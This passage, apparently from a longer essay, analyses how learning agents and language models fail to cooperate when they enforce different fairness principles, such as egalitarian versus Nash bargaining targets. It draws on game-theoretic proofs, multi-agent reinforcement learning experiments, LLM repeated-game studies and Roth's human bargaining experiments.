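In the example, *E*<sub>R</sub> and *E*<sub>C</sub> are Row's and Column's strategies for enforcing the egalitarian target, and *N*<sub>R</sub> and *N*<sub>C</sub> are their strategies for enforcing the Nash target. Both (*E*<sub>R</sub>, *E*<sub>C</sub>) and (*N*<sub>R</sub>, *N*<sub>C</sub>) are equilibria. In the clash, the companies have deployed *E*<sub>R</sub> and *N*<sub>C</sub>.

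1. Since (*N*<sub>R</sub>, *N*<sub>C</sub>) is an equilibrium, nothing Row can play against *N*<sub>C</sub> earns it more than 1.75. *E*<sub>R</sub> is one of the strategies that Row can play, so Row gets at most 1.75 in the clash.
2. Since (*E*<sub>R</sub>, *E*<sub>C</sub>) is an equilibrium, nothing Column can play against *E*<sub>R</sub> earns it more than 2.11. *N*<sub>C</sub> is one of the strategies that Column can play, so Column gets at most 2.11.

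The argument works for any two targets that players can sustain in equilibrium: each player gets at most what the other side's target would give it. If *V*<sub>i</sub> is player *i*'s payoff, and player 1 enforces target *w* while player 2 enforces target *w*′, then

*V*<sub>1</sub>(mismatch) ≤ *V*<sub>1</sub>(*w*′)  and  *V*<sub>2</sub>(mismatch) ≤ *V*<sub>2</sub>(*w*)

Stastny and colleagues state a stronger limit, in which each player gets at most the smaller of its payoffs under the two targets:

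*V*<sub>i</sub>(mismatch) ≤ min{*V*<sub>i</sub>(*w*), *V*<sub>i</sub>(*w*′)}

They say that this follows from the two equilibria alone, but it also assumes that each player does at least as well under the target its own agent enforces as under the other one. The assumption holds in the original clash, where Row gets 2.11 under the egalitarian target and 1.75 under the Nash target, so a limit of 1.75 also keeps Row below its own target. The assumption fails when the principles are exchanged and the agents punish only harmful deviations. The payoffs (2, 3) are then within the limits set by the other side's target, which are 2.11 for Row and 3.5 for Column, but exceed the payoffs of 1.75 and 2.11 that the players' own agents were enforcing.

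The paper considers only principles for which mismatched play is inefficient. This excludes (2, 3), which lies on the Pareto frontier, but an outcome just below it would cause the same difficulty. If the agents' responses to the harmless deviations made them defect together once in every hundred rounds, they would average (1.98, 2.97), which is inefficient but still gives each player more than its own agent's target. So the stronger limit applies when each agent favours its own side, but may fail when each favours the other's.

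Where it does apply, both players would always do better by alternating between the two targets, repeating each schedule for an equal number of rounds, as long as they strictly disagree about which target is better. In the example, the limit is (1.75, 2.11), which gives each player the payoff from the target it likes less. Alternating would give each player the average of its better and worse payoffs, or (1.93, 2.81).

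The limit doesn't apply to some of the earlier results, in which Row got more than 1.75 and Column more than 2.11. Agents that never punished averaged (1.86, 2.52), and agents that restarted after one round of mutual defection averaged (1.83, 2.22). These agents don't punish enough to enforce their targets, so their strategies are not part of any equilibrium that produces those targets. The limit implies that whenever an agent lets a rival do better than the agent's own target would allow, it gives the rival a reason to depart from that target.

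### Two equilibrium strategies that don't form an equilibrium

*E*<sub>R</sub> is a best response to *E*<sub>C</sub>, and *N*<sub>C</sub> is a best response to *N*<sub>R</sub>, but in the original clash *E*<sub>R</sub> meets *N*<sub>C</sub>, and neither is a best response to the other. Against *N*<sub>C</sub>, Row gets 0 by insisting on the egalitarian schedule and would get 1.75 by following the Nash schedule. Against *E*<sub>R</sub>, Column also gets 0 by insisting on the Nash schedule and would get 2.11 by following the egalitarian one. Either company could therefore do better by replacing its agent, even if the other company changed nothing.

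This is true only before the punishments begin. Once both agents have started to defect forever, an agent that goes back to cooperating on its own only hurts itself. From round 10 on, the agents are therefore in an equilibrium in which both always defect. A company that notices the problem in round 20 can no longer fix it without the other company's help.

The threats in these strategies are meant for an opponent that will adjust to them. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) tested one such strategy, which they called Godfather because it makes the opponent an offer it can't refuse. Godfather selects a pair of moves that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, and plays its own half. Whenever the opponent doesn't play the other half, Godfather holds the opponent to its guaranteed payoff in the next round.

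In one experiment, Godfather played against simple learning programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. A learner that remembered its own last move learned that defecting led to punishment, and it averaged 2.95. A learner without this memory couldn't connect the punishment to its own earlier move, and it averaged only 1.38.

Littman and Stone call a strategy like Godfather a leader and the learning programs followers. They didn't report any matches between leaders, but noted that these can go badly because each leader relies on its opponent adapting. Their other leader, Bully, always plays the one move that gives it the highest payoff if the opponent gives in. In their version of Chicken, two Bullies would both defect forever and get 1 each, although either could guarantee itself 1.5 by cooperating.

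Both agents in the clash are leaders. Row's agent would do well against an opponent that learned to accept the egalitarian schedule, and Column's agent would do well against one that learned to accept the Nash schedule. Whether either company should make its agent give in, and how long the agent should hold out first, depends on what that company expects the other to do.

### How far the payoffs can fall

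The upper limit doesn't rule out results much worse than (1.75, 2.11). Stastny and colleagues also prove that mismatched agents can fall to the threat point or below it. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the players face the same stage game in every round and discount later payoffs, that they can reach each target with a fixed schedule of moves, without randomising, and that each player strictly prefers the target its own agent enforces to being punished. Under these assumptions, there are strategies that achieve each target when both agents share it, but eventually leave both players with no more than their punishment payoffs when the agents have different targets.

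The proof constructs these strategies. Its steps, filled in slightly, are as follows.

1. Each agent follows the schedule for its own target until the other player makes a move that doesn't fit. From the next round on, it plays the move that leaves the other player with the lowest possible payoff, and never stops. Two agents with the same schedule never trigger this punishment, so they still reach their target.
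2. Two agents with different targets must trigger it. If no move ever failed to fit, play would follow both schedules at once and produce both targets, which is impossible because their payoffs differ. So at some point one agent, say Column's, sees a deviation and starts to punish.
3. Row's agent must then see a deviation too. If Column's punishing moves kept fitting Row's schedule, Row would go on receiving the payoffs of its own target. But a player under punishment can't get more than its punishment payoff, and Row's target is worth more than that.
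4. Both agents now punish for ever. The best reply to Column's punishing move would give Row exactly its punishment payoff. Row's agent chooses its move to hurt Column, which may or may not be the best reply, so Row gets its punishment payoff or less. The same applies to Column.

In the running example, defection is both the harshest punishment and the best reply to it, so the players get exactly their threat-point payoffs. They can get less in other games, such as the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game above, where matching on Bach gives (4, 1) and matching on Stravinsky gives (2, 2). Suppose Row's agent maximises the sum of the payoffs, so it targets Bach, and Column's agent maximises the smaller payoff, so it targets Stravinsky. They choose different options in the first round and get (0, 0).

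Row's agent now plays Bach, the move that hurts Column most, because it limits Column to at most 1. Column's agent likewise plays Stravinsky, which limits Row to at most 2. Both agents were already playing these moves, so nothing changes and both players get 0 forever. By randomising, Row could have guaranteed 4/3 and Column 2/3. In this game, an observer couldn't tell whether the agents were punishing each other or each still waiting for the other to follow the schedule.

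Because the proposition assumes discounting, it limits only what the players earn after the punishments start, and their earlier cooperation still has some value. With a discount factor of 0.96, which Stastny and colleagues use in most of their experiments, the clash in the running example is worth as much as a steady 0.57 per round to Row and 0.72 to Column. Accepting the other's target would be worth about 1.79 per round to Row and 2.23 to Column.

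The result also applies only to some strategies. It shows that an agent can perform perfectly with a copy of itself but fail completely with an agent that has a different target, even if that agent also performs perfectly with its own copy. An agent with milder punishments may do better. Separately trained agents don't usually learn permanent punishments, and their measured results fall at various points between perfect performance and complete failure.

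### Choosing a target is also a game

If the choice of target matters this much, each company should consider what the other will choose. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* suggests treating the agents as moves in a game between their principals, the people or organisations that deploy them. In the example, each principal can deploy an agent that enforces either the egalitarian target or the Nash target. If the agents check every move and punish for ever, the long-run payoffs are as follows:

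| | Column's agent enforces egalitarian | Column's agent enforces Nash |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's agent enforces egalitarian** | (2.11, 2.11) | (0, 0) |
| **Row's agent enforces Nash** | (0, 0) | (1.75, 3.5) |

This is another version of Bach or Stravinsky, traditionally called the battle of the sexes. Both principals want to match, but Row's principal prefers to match on the egalitarian target and Column's prefers the Nash target. Matching on either target is an equilibrium, so the principals again need a way to select one.

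In a third equilibrium, both principals choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options. If Row's principal chooses the egalitarian target with probability *p*, Column's principal gets 2.11*p* from choosing it too and 3.5(1 − *p*) from choosing the Nash target. These are equal at *p* ≈ 0.62. By the same calculation with Row's payoffs, Column's principal chooses the egalitarian target with probability 0.45.

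In the random equilibrium, the agents have different targets about 51% of the time. In 34% of cases each enforces the target that favours itself, and in 17% each enforces the target that favours the other agent. The expected payoffs are 0.96 for Row and 1.32 for Column, so both do much worse than they would under either target. This equilibrium is a reasonable description of the position of two companies that have no way to communicate and no precedent to follow, though it isn't a forecast of what they would do.

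If the agents punish only harmful deviations, the lower left entry becomes (2, 3). The game then resembles Chicken, because a principal that adopts the target favouring the other side is safe whatever the other does. Row's principal gets at least 1.75 by choosing the Nash target, and Column's gets at least 2.11 by choosing the egalitarian one. In the random equilibrium, Row's principal insists on its favourite target only about 19% of the time and Column's about 6%, so they clash in roughly 1% of cases. The expected payoffs rise to 1.99 for Row and 2.83 for Column. Each principal still gets a slightly higher payoff by insisting if the other yields, but ignoring favourable deviations removes most of the risk in this equilibrium.

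The principals can't settle the matter by applying either principle of fairness to the choice of target, because each one selects its own target. Suppose they can pick either target or any mixture of the two, and get (0, 0) if they fail to agree. The egalitarian solution here is the egalitarian target, because putting any weight on the Nash target lowers the smaller payoff. The Nash bargaining solution is the Nash target, because it has the largest product of gains.

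This happens because both principles satisfy contraction independence. When the options shrink to the two targets and their mixtures, each principle still selects its original target, as long as the threat point stays the same. The two principals will therefore disagree in the same way however often they repeat the exercise.

If the agents used a coin toss that both can observe to pick between the two targets, both would do better than the (0, 0) they get from a clash, whatever the odds. With a fair coin the expected payoffs are (1.93, 2.81). But both principals must first accept the coin and its odds. Row's principal could ask for a 90% chance of the egalitarian target, and Column's for a 90% chance of the Nash target, so they would then have to bargain over the odds.

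Stastny and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a norm. A higher-order norm is a rule for choosing between norms, and two agents may have different higher-order norms, just as they may have different targets. Adding a level helps only if the agents are more likely to agree on the higher-order norm than on the target. They may well be, since two companies that dispute how to divide a surplus could still accept a coin toss or an arbitrator. But the structure of the game doesn't guarantee this.

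Proposals for cooperative learning agents usually stop the regress by assuming that the agents or their designers agree at some level. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Riché and Clifton describe an agent that learns to optimise a welfare function and punishes its counterpart if it detects that the counterpart isn't doing the same. They say that principals who select equilibria independently may get poor results and need to coordinate when designing their agents. Without that coordination, two such agents with different welfare functions would each be designed to punish the other.

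*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) observes that agents trained separately in self-play are often incompatible even when their interests are identical. It notes that earlier work on this problem assumed the players could agree on a shared learning algorithm but not on names for their moves and observations. Agreement on an algorithm is easier to assume for partners who want the same result than for Row and Column, who would each prefer a different one.

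## Experiments with separately trained agents

To test whether learning agents clash as these calculations predict, researchers can train agents separately and then pair them. The self-play result is the average payoff of two agents from the same training run, and the cross-play result is the average payoff of two agents from different runs. If the cross-play result is much lower, the agents have learned to cooperate only with the partners they trained with. That can happen for many reasons, so an experiment on fairness also has to compare pairs that share a fairness principle with pairs that don't.

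Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues made this comparison in a small matrix game in a March 2021 working draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*. Later that year, the workshop paper in which Stastny and colleagues introduced normative disagreement added a game played through longer sequences of moves.

### One principle against another

The matrix game is the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game from the previous section, with payoffs of (4, 1) for matching on Bach, (2, 2) for matching on Stravinsky and zero for a mismatch. The control is a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the best outcome under every principle.

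The first set of agents used a variant of approximate Markov tit-for-tat in which the researchers could choose the welfare function that the cooperative policy maximised. One version maximised the sum of the payoffs, so its target was Bach in every round. The inequity-averse version maximised the sum minus a penalty that grew with the gap between the players' recent earnings. Moving from Bach to Stravinsky lowers the sum by 1 point and the gap by 3, so the target becomes Stravinsky once the penalty exceeds a third of a point per point of gap.

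The draft gives these averages over 40 training runs, with 100 rounds in each episode:

| Pair | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|
| Two sum-maximisers, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Two sum-maximisers, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Two inequity-averse agents, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Two inequity-averse agents, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

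Separate training alone lowers the sum-maximisers' payoffs only slightly and the inequity-averse agents' payoffs not at all. The collapse in the last row, which leaves both players with payoffs below the threat point of (1.33, 0.67), must therefore occur because the two agents follow different principles.

The agents reached zero without punishing each other. A player who chooses Stravinsky against Bach gains nothing, so the running total that triggers punishment never reaches its threshold, and each agent keeps playing its half of its own target. In the workshop paper, Stastny and colleagues agree that an agent shouldn't treat this kind of disagreement as defection, but point out that the algorithm has no other way to react. They later built an agent that can switch principles.

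The result was also zero regardless of which player had which principle. If Row's agent maximises the sum and Column's is inequity-averse, each keeps playing the option its own side prefers. If they swap principles, each plays the option the other side prefers, so they still never match. The same swap could lead to mutual cooperation in the running example, where the players can earn something without matching moves.

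### Agents that find their own targets

The researchers chose the principles in that experiment. They also tested an algorithm that has no welfare function at all, to see which targets it would find. This algorithm, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), came from Foerster and colleagues in 2018. It changes player 1's policy by the rule

*θ*<sub>1</sub> ← *θ*<sub>1</sub> + *δ* ∇<sub>1</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub> + *δη* (∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>T</sup> ∇<sub>1</sub>∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>2</sub>

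Here *θ*<sub>1</sub> is the list of numbers that defines player 1's policy, *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub> are the players' payoffs, ∇<sub>1</sub> and ∇<sub>2</sub> measure how a payoff responds to small changes in each player's policy, and *δ* and *η* set the step sizes. The first added term is ordinary learning, in which player 1 adjusts its policy to raise its own payoff. The second accounts for player 2's learning. Player 2 will shift its policy to raise *V*<sub>2</sub>, and player 1's policy affects the direction of that shift, so player 1 also adjusts its policy to make player 2's next step more useful to player 1. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, such agents can learn to reciprocate, because reciprocation rewards the other player for learning to cooperate.

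Each LOLA agent remembered only the previous pair of moves. The researchers trained 40 pairs of agents, then randomly formed 40 new pairs from agents trained in different runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the new pairs cooperated. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the average payoffs fell from (2.69, 1.34) for the original pairs (self-play) to (1.30, 0.70) for the new pairs (cross-play).

The self-play results fell mostly into three clusters. Some pairs always played Bach and got (4, 1), some always played Stravinsky and got (2, 2), and others alternated and got (3, 1.5). Stastny and colleagues attribute the clusters to the agents' short memory, which leaves few other ways of cooperating consistently. The three outcomes happen to maximise, respectively, the sum of the payoffs, the inequity-averse welfare function and the product of the payoffs. Agents using the same algorithm in the same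 game therefore reached outcomes that fit three different principles, without having been given any principle.

Every efficient outcome in this game satisfies *x*/2 + *y* = 3. The self-play average reaches about 90% of that total, and the cross-play average only 45%. Since self-play also falls short, a small part of the loss in cross-play may come from imperfect training. The cross-play average is also very close to the threat point.

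These averages combine pairs that had the same target with pairs that didn't. In the workshop paper, Stastny and colleagues separate the two by classifying LOLA agents by the welfare function that best fits their self-play payoffs. Across the asymmetric games, they report mild losses in cross-play between agents with the same welfare function and severe losses between agents with different ones.

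The draft suggests that LOLA agents may have learned to punish departures from their own pattern, much as tit-for-tat does, but doesn't test this separately. Even without punishment, some pairs would do badly. If Row's agent alternated regardless of what happened and Column's agent always played Stravinsky, they would match every other round and get average payoffs of (1, 1).

### A game in which the agents do punish

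The workshop paper's second asymmetric game is a variant of the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid and collect coins. In the original version, a player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. This version is symmetric, and separately trained agents usually cooperate in it.

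In the asymmetric version, a Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin appear at the same time. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, while only the player of the Disagreement coin's colour can collect that coin. The total payoff is highest if the players always take the Cooperation coin, but this benefits one player more than the other. An inequity-averse principle therefore lets the player who benefits less occasionally take a Disagreement coin.

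Payoffs from the two games are not directly comparable, and choosing one welfare function to measure success would take a side in the disagreement. Stastny and colleagues therefore use a normalised score:

score = max over *w* of [*w*(outcome) − *w*(failure)] / [*w*(best) − *w*(failure)]

For each welfare function *w* in the experiment, the fraction measures how far the agents got from complete failure to the best outcome under that function. The score is the largest of these fractions. In the matrix game, (4, 1) and (2, 2) both score 1, because each is the best outcome under one of the two welfare functions, and (0, 0) scores 0. The score therefore shows whether the agents cooperated, regardless of which of them benefited. It also depends on which welfare functions are included. Alternating between Bach and Stravinsky is exactly the Nash bargaining solution, but it scores only 0.9, which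 is its fraction for the sum of payoffs.

In the asymmetric Coin Game, separately trained tit-for-tat agents score 0.82 if both maximise the sum and 0.95 if both are inequity-averse. When one maximises the sum and the other is inequity-averse, they score 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent has which role.

The low score, unlike the zero in the matrix game, involves punishment. In this game, Stastny and colleagues saw agents mistake a partner's principled moves for defection. They had also made the punishments harsher than in the original algorithm. A punishing agent tries to keep its partner's reward as low as possible rather than merely acting selfishly, if necessary by waiting and leaving its own coins on the grid. If both agents do this perfectly, neither collects anything.

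The structure of the game may explain why the roles matter so much. Suppose Red benefits more from the Cooperation coins. If Red's agent maximises the sum and Blue's is inequity-averse, Blue's agent takes some Disagreement coins as compensation, and Red's agent punishes this as a breach. If they swap principles, Red's agent would let Blue take the extra coins, but Blue's agent, which now maximises the sum, keeps collecting Cooperation coins instead, so Red's agent has nothing to punish.

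If this explanation is right, companies that each chose the principle that suited them would produce the pairing that scores 0.12, so the average of the two scores, 0.52, would be a poor guide to what happens in practice.

LOLA agents are less informative in this game because they nearly always learned a fairly equal division. The researchers labelled agents "utilitarian" if their total payoff came slightly closer to the maximum, but the two groups were so similar that pairing agents from different groups caused little extra failure.

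### How far the 2021 results go

The two tit-for-tat experiments come close to isolating the effect of disagreement over fairness, because agents with the same principle cooperate even when they have never met, while some pairs with different principles almost completely fail to cooperate. But the researchers set up the experiments to make the principles easy to compare.

The researchers gave every agent a correct model of the game, including its partner's rewards. Companies that train agents for real negotiations may not know those rewards. The researchers also chose the training settings that worked best in self-play. In Bach or Stravinsky, they left out agents that were trained to maximise the sum of rewards but learned to play Stravinsky with their training partner. Leaving them out makes sense in a test of two principles, but it hides another source of conflict, because a company can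 specify one target and get an agent that enforces another. In the Coin Game, they discarded the LOLA runs in which neither agent became competent at collecting coins.

The choice of principles was partly a matter of convenience. Standard reinforcement learning values a move by its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, which works for a sum of payoffs and for the inequity-averse function in the draft. The Nash bargaining solution depends on the product of two long-run averages, which doesn't break down into rewards for single rounds. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the product is 4 in a round of either Bach or Stravinsky, so an agent rewarded for the product in each round would see no benefit in alternating, even though the average payoffs from alternating, 3 and 1.5, have a product of 4.5.

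Neither paper directly tests an egalitarian agent against a Nash agent, and no such test seems to have appeared since. The LOLA cross-play pairs in the draft probably included some in which one agent had learned to alternate and the other to play only Stravinsky. Those pairs would be close to such a test, but the draft doesn't report them separately. The clash in the running example is therefore a calculated result, supported by experiments on a closely related pair of principles.

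### Language models in the battle of the sexes

More recent experiments mostly use large language models, which respond to a written description of the game and the moves so far. These models aren't built to enforce a target outcome, so when they fail to cooperate, the cause may be poor play rather than a disagreement over fairness. To isolate the effect of such a disagreement, an experiment would need a game in which principles of fairness recommend different outcomes, models that follow those principles consistently, and a comparison with pairs of models that follow the same principle.

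Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, in ten-round games. In their version of the battle of the sexes, the players get (10, 7) if both choose football, (7, 10) if both choose ballet, and nothing if they choose differently. The game is symmetric, and people often settle into alternating between football and ballet, which gives each player an average of 8.5 per round.

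When GPT-4 played against a simple program that alternated between the two options, it kept choosing its own favourite and matched the program in only half of the rounds. GPT-4 earned an average of 5 points and the program 3.5. Changing the wording, labels and payoffs didn't stop GPT-4 from repeating its preferred option. It could recognise the pattern, though. When asked to predict the program's next move, it was correct from the fifth round on, or from the third if it was only observing the game. Asking GPT-4 to make a prediction before choosing its own move improved coordination, including with human players.

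GPT-4's constant choice is better evidence of poor play than of normative disagreement. It favours one player in a symmetric game, so no impartial principle singles it out. GPT-4 also could not have won a better deal by holding out, because the program would have alternated regardless of what GPT-4 did.

GPT-4's play in the Prisoner's Dilemma looks more like a trigger strategy. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. When the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, it became more forgiving. But when they told it in advance that its partner would defect only once, it defected throughout, which earns the most against such a partner. A player that knows when the game will end has good reason to defect, so GPT-4's refusal to cooperate may not have been a punishment.

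Akata and colleagues also compare models by dividing each player's points by the most it could have earned had both players acted to its advantage. By this measure, perfect turn-taking in the battle of the sexes scores 0.85, while a player who always gets its way scores 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.798 over the wider family of games that includes the battle of the sexes. Unlike the normalised score in the Coin Game experiments, this measure depends on both how well the players cooperated and who got the better deal.

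Later models vary widely in how well they coordinate. *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested four of them in a repeated battle of the sexes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated fairly well from the first round and almost perfectly by the end. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B tended to start with opposing choices. GPT-4o went on to coordinate moderately well, Mistral Large remained somewhat misaligned, and Llama stayed largely uncoordinated.

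Letting the models talk doesn't necessarily help them coordinate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), messages consistently improved coordination in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the battle of the sexes, models coordinated less well with messages than without them. The results differed considerably between models and between Arabic, English and Vietnamese, and the study used fewer runs for the battle of the sexes because of the cost, so it is weak evidence against communication in general.

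More deliberation can also make coordination harder. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had pairs of identical models play 50 rounds of a game in which player A prefers opera and player B prefers football. They used two sizes of Llama-3 and two of Qwen2.5. When the models had to name a move immediately, the pairs that coordinated chose opera in essentially every round, which gave player B the lower payoff. When the models reasoned first, player B began to hold out for football and coordination got worse.

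The models may have settled on opera because the prompt listed it first, regardless of whether it was fair, so this result may not show that agents become less willing to accept an unequal deal once they think about it. The result is also harder to interpret because the researchers compared how often each player chose each option with the frequencies in a Nash equilibrium. On this measure, a pair that took turns perfectly would look like a partial failure, because each player would choose each option half of the time, which matches no equilibrium of a single round.

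Other researchers have addressed both problems. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a second version of the battle of the sexes that swaps the two options' payoffs, which separates a preference for a label from a preference for an outcome. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) proposes measures of turn-taking itself. It uses a related game in which the players must choose different options, and one gets 3 while the other gets 2. Strict turn-taking and a fair coin toss each round both give each player 2.5 on average, so payoffs alone can't distinguish them.

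Even recent frontier models haven't mastered these games. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026) tested models against copies of themselves on a scale where 0 is the worst Nash equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. GPT-5.6 scored at least 0.86 in four of seven types of game, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the battle of the sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods games, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared benefit. Some smaller open models did worse than the worst equilibrium in the battle of the sexes. These scores measure how well a model coordinates with itself, not how well it would coordinate with a model whose developers had trained it to prefer a different outcome.

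### Matches between different models

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also paired different models, including models from different developers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two large models could cooperate for the whole game, but the smallest Llama model defected so often that cooperation broke down with any larger partner. Overall, which equilibrium the players reached and who earned more depended on whether a model was player A or player B. This suggests that the results came from a convention in the prompt, and gives little reason to think that the developers had trained their models to follow competing principles.

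The large models' cooperation also depended heavily on how the moves were labelled. They cooperated in every round when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect" and they had to answer immediately, but this pattern disappeared with neutral labels. Two companies that deployed the same model could therefore get different behaviour if they described the same game in different words.

To summarise the possible matches among many agents, Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, treat each training algorithm as one option in a larger game. They repeatedly sample agents from different training runs, measure the payoffs of every combination, and analyse the resulting payoff tables. For the separately trained tit-for-tat agents of 2021, this method would produce almost the same payoff table as the original Bach or Stravinsky game,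 so no single algorithm would be best.

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, use this kind of analysis for language models that negotiate how to divide a set of items. Each side values the items differently, so different principles of fairness could lead to different divisions. But each option in their larger game is a whole model, with all its negotiating habits. If two models did badly together, we couldn't tell from the payoff table whether they disagreed about fairness, bargained too hard or misjudged what the other side wanted.

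*TERMS Bench*, a benchmark for price negotiation under hidden information, is better suited to finding the cause of a failure. Its designers specify the counterpart's hidden type, policy and payoffs, so they can trace a bad result to a particular weakness in the model under test. The benchmark measures negotiating skill, and a negotiation over price alone would be a poor test of fairness principles if both sides care only about money. Every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses, so the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions all split the gains from trade equally.

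The same method would work in a game where the principles do diverge. In the running example, researchers could tell both models all the payoffs, instruct Row's model to enforce equal gains and Column's to enforce the largest product, and compare these mixed pairs with pairs given matching instructions. If the matching pairs cooperated and the mixed pairs did not, poor play alone could not explain the failure.

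## What people do when two fairness rules compete

Since the late 1970s, economists have run bargaining experiments in which two fairness rules recommend different results. Most of these experiments use a single negotiation, so if it fails, both people lose a possible prize but no rounds of punishment follow. They still show how often people with rival ideas of fairness fail to agree, and how they try to avoid failing.

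### Equal chances or equal money

*Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) describes a game that Roth and Malouf introduced in 1979. Two players divide 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gives its holder a 1% chance of winning their own cash prize, which may differ from the other player's. If they don't agree before time runs out, neither gets anything. Each player can only win their prize or nothing, so attitudes to risk don't matter and a player's payoff is their chance of winning. The game is symmetric in these payoffs, so the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions all give each player 50 tickets.

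Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, used this game with a $20 prize for one player and a $5 prize for the other. With 50 tickets each, the players can expect $10 and $2.50 on average. Giving the $5 player 80 tickets and the $20 player 20 equalises their expected winnings at $4 each. If we measure payoffs in dollars, this 80/20 division is the egalitarian solution, while the 50/50 division is still the Nash bargaining solution because it doesn't depend on units. The players therefore face much the same choice as Row and Column.

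In the 1979 experiment, agreements clustered tightly around 50/50 when each player knew only their own prize, or when the prizes were equal. But when both knew that the prizes were unequal, the agreements formed two clusters, one at equal chances and one at equal expected money. Theories such as Nash's predict no difference, since learning the other player's prize doesn't change anyone's chances under any division. But the information let the player with the smaller prize argue for more tickets.

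The argument seems to have worked only for money. In a 1981 experiment, Roth and colleagues expressed the prizes in chips, and in one condition told each player how many chips the other could win but not what those chips were worth. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that these players mostly agreed on equal chances of winning, however many chips each could win. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reports instead that they tended to equalise expected chips, but Roth's own accounts are the better evidence about his experiment. Those accounts suggest that people equalise a quantity they can count only if they believe the other side will take the comparison seriously.

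### When negotiations fail

The 1982 experiment varied which players knew both prizes. In half of the pairs, the instructions also told both players who would know what. In the other half, players knew only that their opponent might or might not have been told their prize. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the share of negotiations that failed in each condition:

| Who knew both prizes | Both players knew who knew what | Players were unsure what the other knew |
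|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The second cluster of agreements, at equal expected money, appeared only when the $5 player knew both prizes. When both players knew who knew what, 14% of negotiations failed if neither knew both prizes and 17% failed if both did, so a rival fairness rule was apparently not enough to make negotiations fail. The large increase in failures came when players were unsure what the other knew.

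Bargaining fails most often, 33% of the time, when the $5 player knows both prizes but the $20 player hasn't seen the other prize. The $5 player asks for more than half of the tickets, explaining that their own prize is small. The $20 player honestly doubts this, but Roth points out that the $5 player can't tell whether the doubt is sincere or a bargaining ploy. Row's and Column's agents similarly struggle to tell a different idea of fairness from cheating.

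When players were unsure what the other knew, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms in their agreements but reached fewer of them, so on average they gained nothing from knowing both prizes. For example, a player who gets 50 tickets in every agreement and fails to agree 8% of the time wins the prize 46% of the time. If 33% of negotiations fail, that player needs about 69 tickets per agreement to do equally well. The opponent then gets 31 tickets per agreement and wins about 21% of the time. A player can therefore insist on a favourable rule without reducing its own average chance of winning, even though the opponent's chance falls.

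### Learning which rule to expect

Roth and Schoumaker thought people might choose between the two rules based on what they expected their opponent to accept. They tested this with 30 students in three groups of 10. Half the students in each group could win $40 and the other half $10, and everyone knew both prizes.

Each game had two stages. Both players first demanded a share of the tickets. If the demands added up to more than 100%, each player chose whether to repeat the demand or accept what the other had offered. Suppose the $40 player demands 50% and the $10 player demands 80%. If the $10 player accepts, they get 50% if the other player repeats. If they repeat, they get 80% if the other accepts and nothing if the other also repeats. The best choice depends on how likely each player thinks the other is to repeat. The paper's model treats accepting as a certain 50% for the $10 player,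 who should therefore repeat only if the chance that the other repeats is below 37.5%. The limit for the $40 player is 60%.

For the first 15 games, students in two of the groups unknowingly played against a computer. In one group the computer steered them towards equal expected money, and in the other towards equal chances. Students in the control group played each other throughout. In the last 10 games, everyone played against members of their own group and could see how each opponent had behaved in games 11 to 15. Each group played 50 of these last games.

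| What the computer had taught | $40 player's average share | $10 player's average share | Failed negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal expected money | 27.3% | 69.5% | 9 of 50 |
| Nothing (control group) | 43.2% | 55.7% | 15 of 50 |
| Equal chances | 49.7% | 50.2% | 9 of 50 |

The shares are averages over successful negotiations. The groups kept their different habits for all 10 games, although they were now playing the same game against people. Both trained groups reached agreement more often than the control group, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

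Some students also lost tickets by being too accommodating. For example, if the $40 player demands 50%, the $10 player demands 65%, and both then accept the other's offer, the $40 player gets 35% and the $10 player gets 50%, leaving 15% of the tickets unused.

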